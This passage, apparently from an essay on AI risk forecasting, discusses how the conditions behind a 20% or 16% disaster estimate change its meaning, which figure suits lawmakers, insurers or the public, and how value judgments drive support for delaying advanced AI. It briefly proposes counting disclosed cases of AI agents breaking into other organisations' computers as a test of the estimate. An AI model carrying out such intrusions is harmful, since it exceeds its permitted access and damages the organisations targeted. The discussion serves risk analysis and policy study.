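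Each condition affects the answer. Without the assumption about rivals, a reader could not tell whether the 20% already included a race. The treatment of expiring measures would matter more if Congress passed a three-year freeze on state laws, because the projection would need an assumption about what states did in the final two years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker whose AI bill failed, complaining that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

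The definition of harm includes an attack that seriously injures sixty people, which would not threaten humanity's survival. The 20% therefore can't be compared with Ord's 10%, which covers an existential catastrophe over a century.

Five years without a disaster would be weak evidence against either figure, so the authors could add a prediction that outsiders can check sooner, such as the number of publicly disclosed cases in 2027 in which an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers. To test their risk estimate this way, they would have to say in advance how many cases they expect and why those cases are relevant to the larger danger.

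### Which figure for which purpose

A lawmaker considering one new AI rule needs the current-policy figure and an estimate of the risk with the rule in place. A government deciding whether to start or abolish an entire AI safety programme needs a no-action figure that excludes it. An insurer or a hospital needs the expected-response forecast. A warning for the general public should give that forecast with the current-policy figure beside it, so readers can see that the outcome is not fixed.

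Some disagreements about these choices are factual. Researchers can study whether unfulfilled warnings reduce trust, whether companies obey the laws, and whether people understand two figures better than one. Better evidence should bring the two sides closer.

Other disagreements are about values. Two people might accept the same 16% forecast and disagree about whether to delay advanced AI. Suppose, for simplicity, that a delay would certainly prevent the disaster. One person thinks failing to prevent it would be 20 times as bad as delaying for no reason, and so supports a delay if the risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. The other thinks it would be only three times as bad, and so would support one only if the risk is above 25%. They have no reason to argue about the baseline, since changing it would only hide this disagreement.

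People may also disagree about whether an author should choose a figure for its effect on readers. Someone who mainly fears complacency might put the 20% in the headline, or the 16% if needless alarm is the greater worry. Either figure would be accurate if its conditions were stated. If an experiment showed that the larger figure prompted more useful action, a follower of Jonas would have a good reason to lead with it. Someone who thinks an author owes readers an honest forecast would still lead with the 16%.
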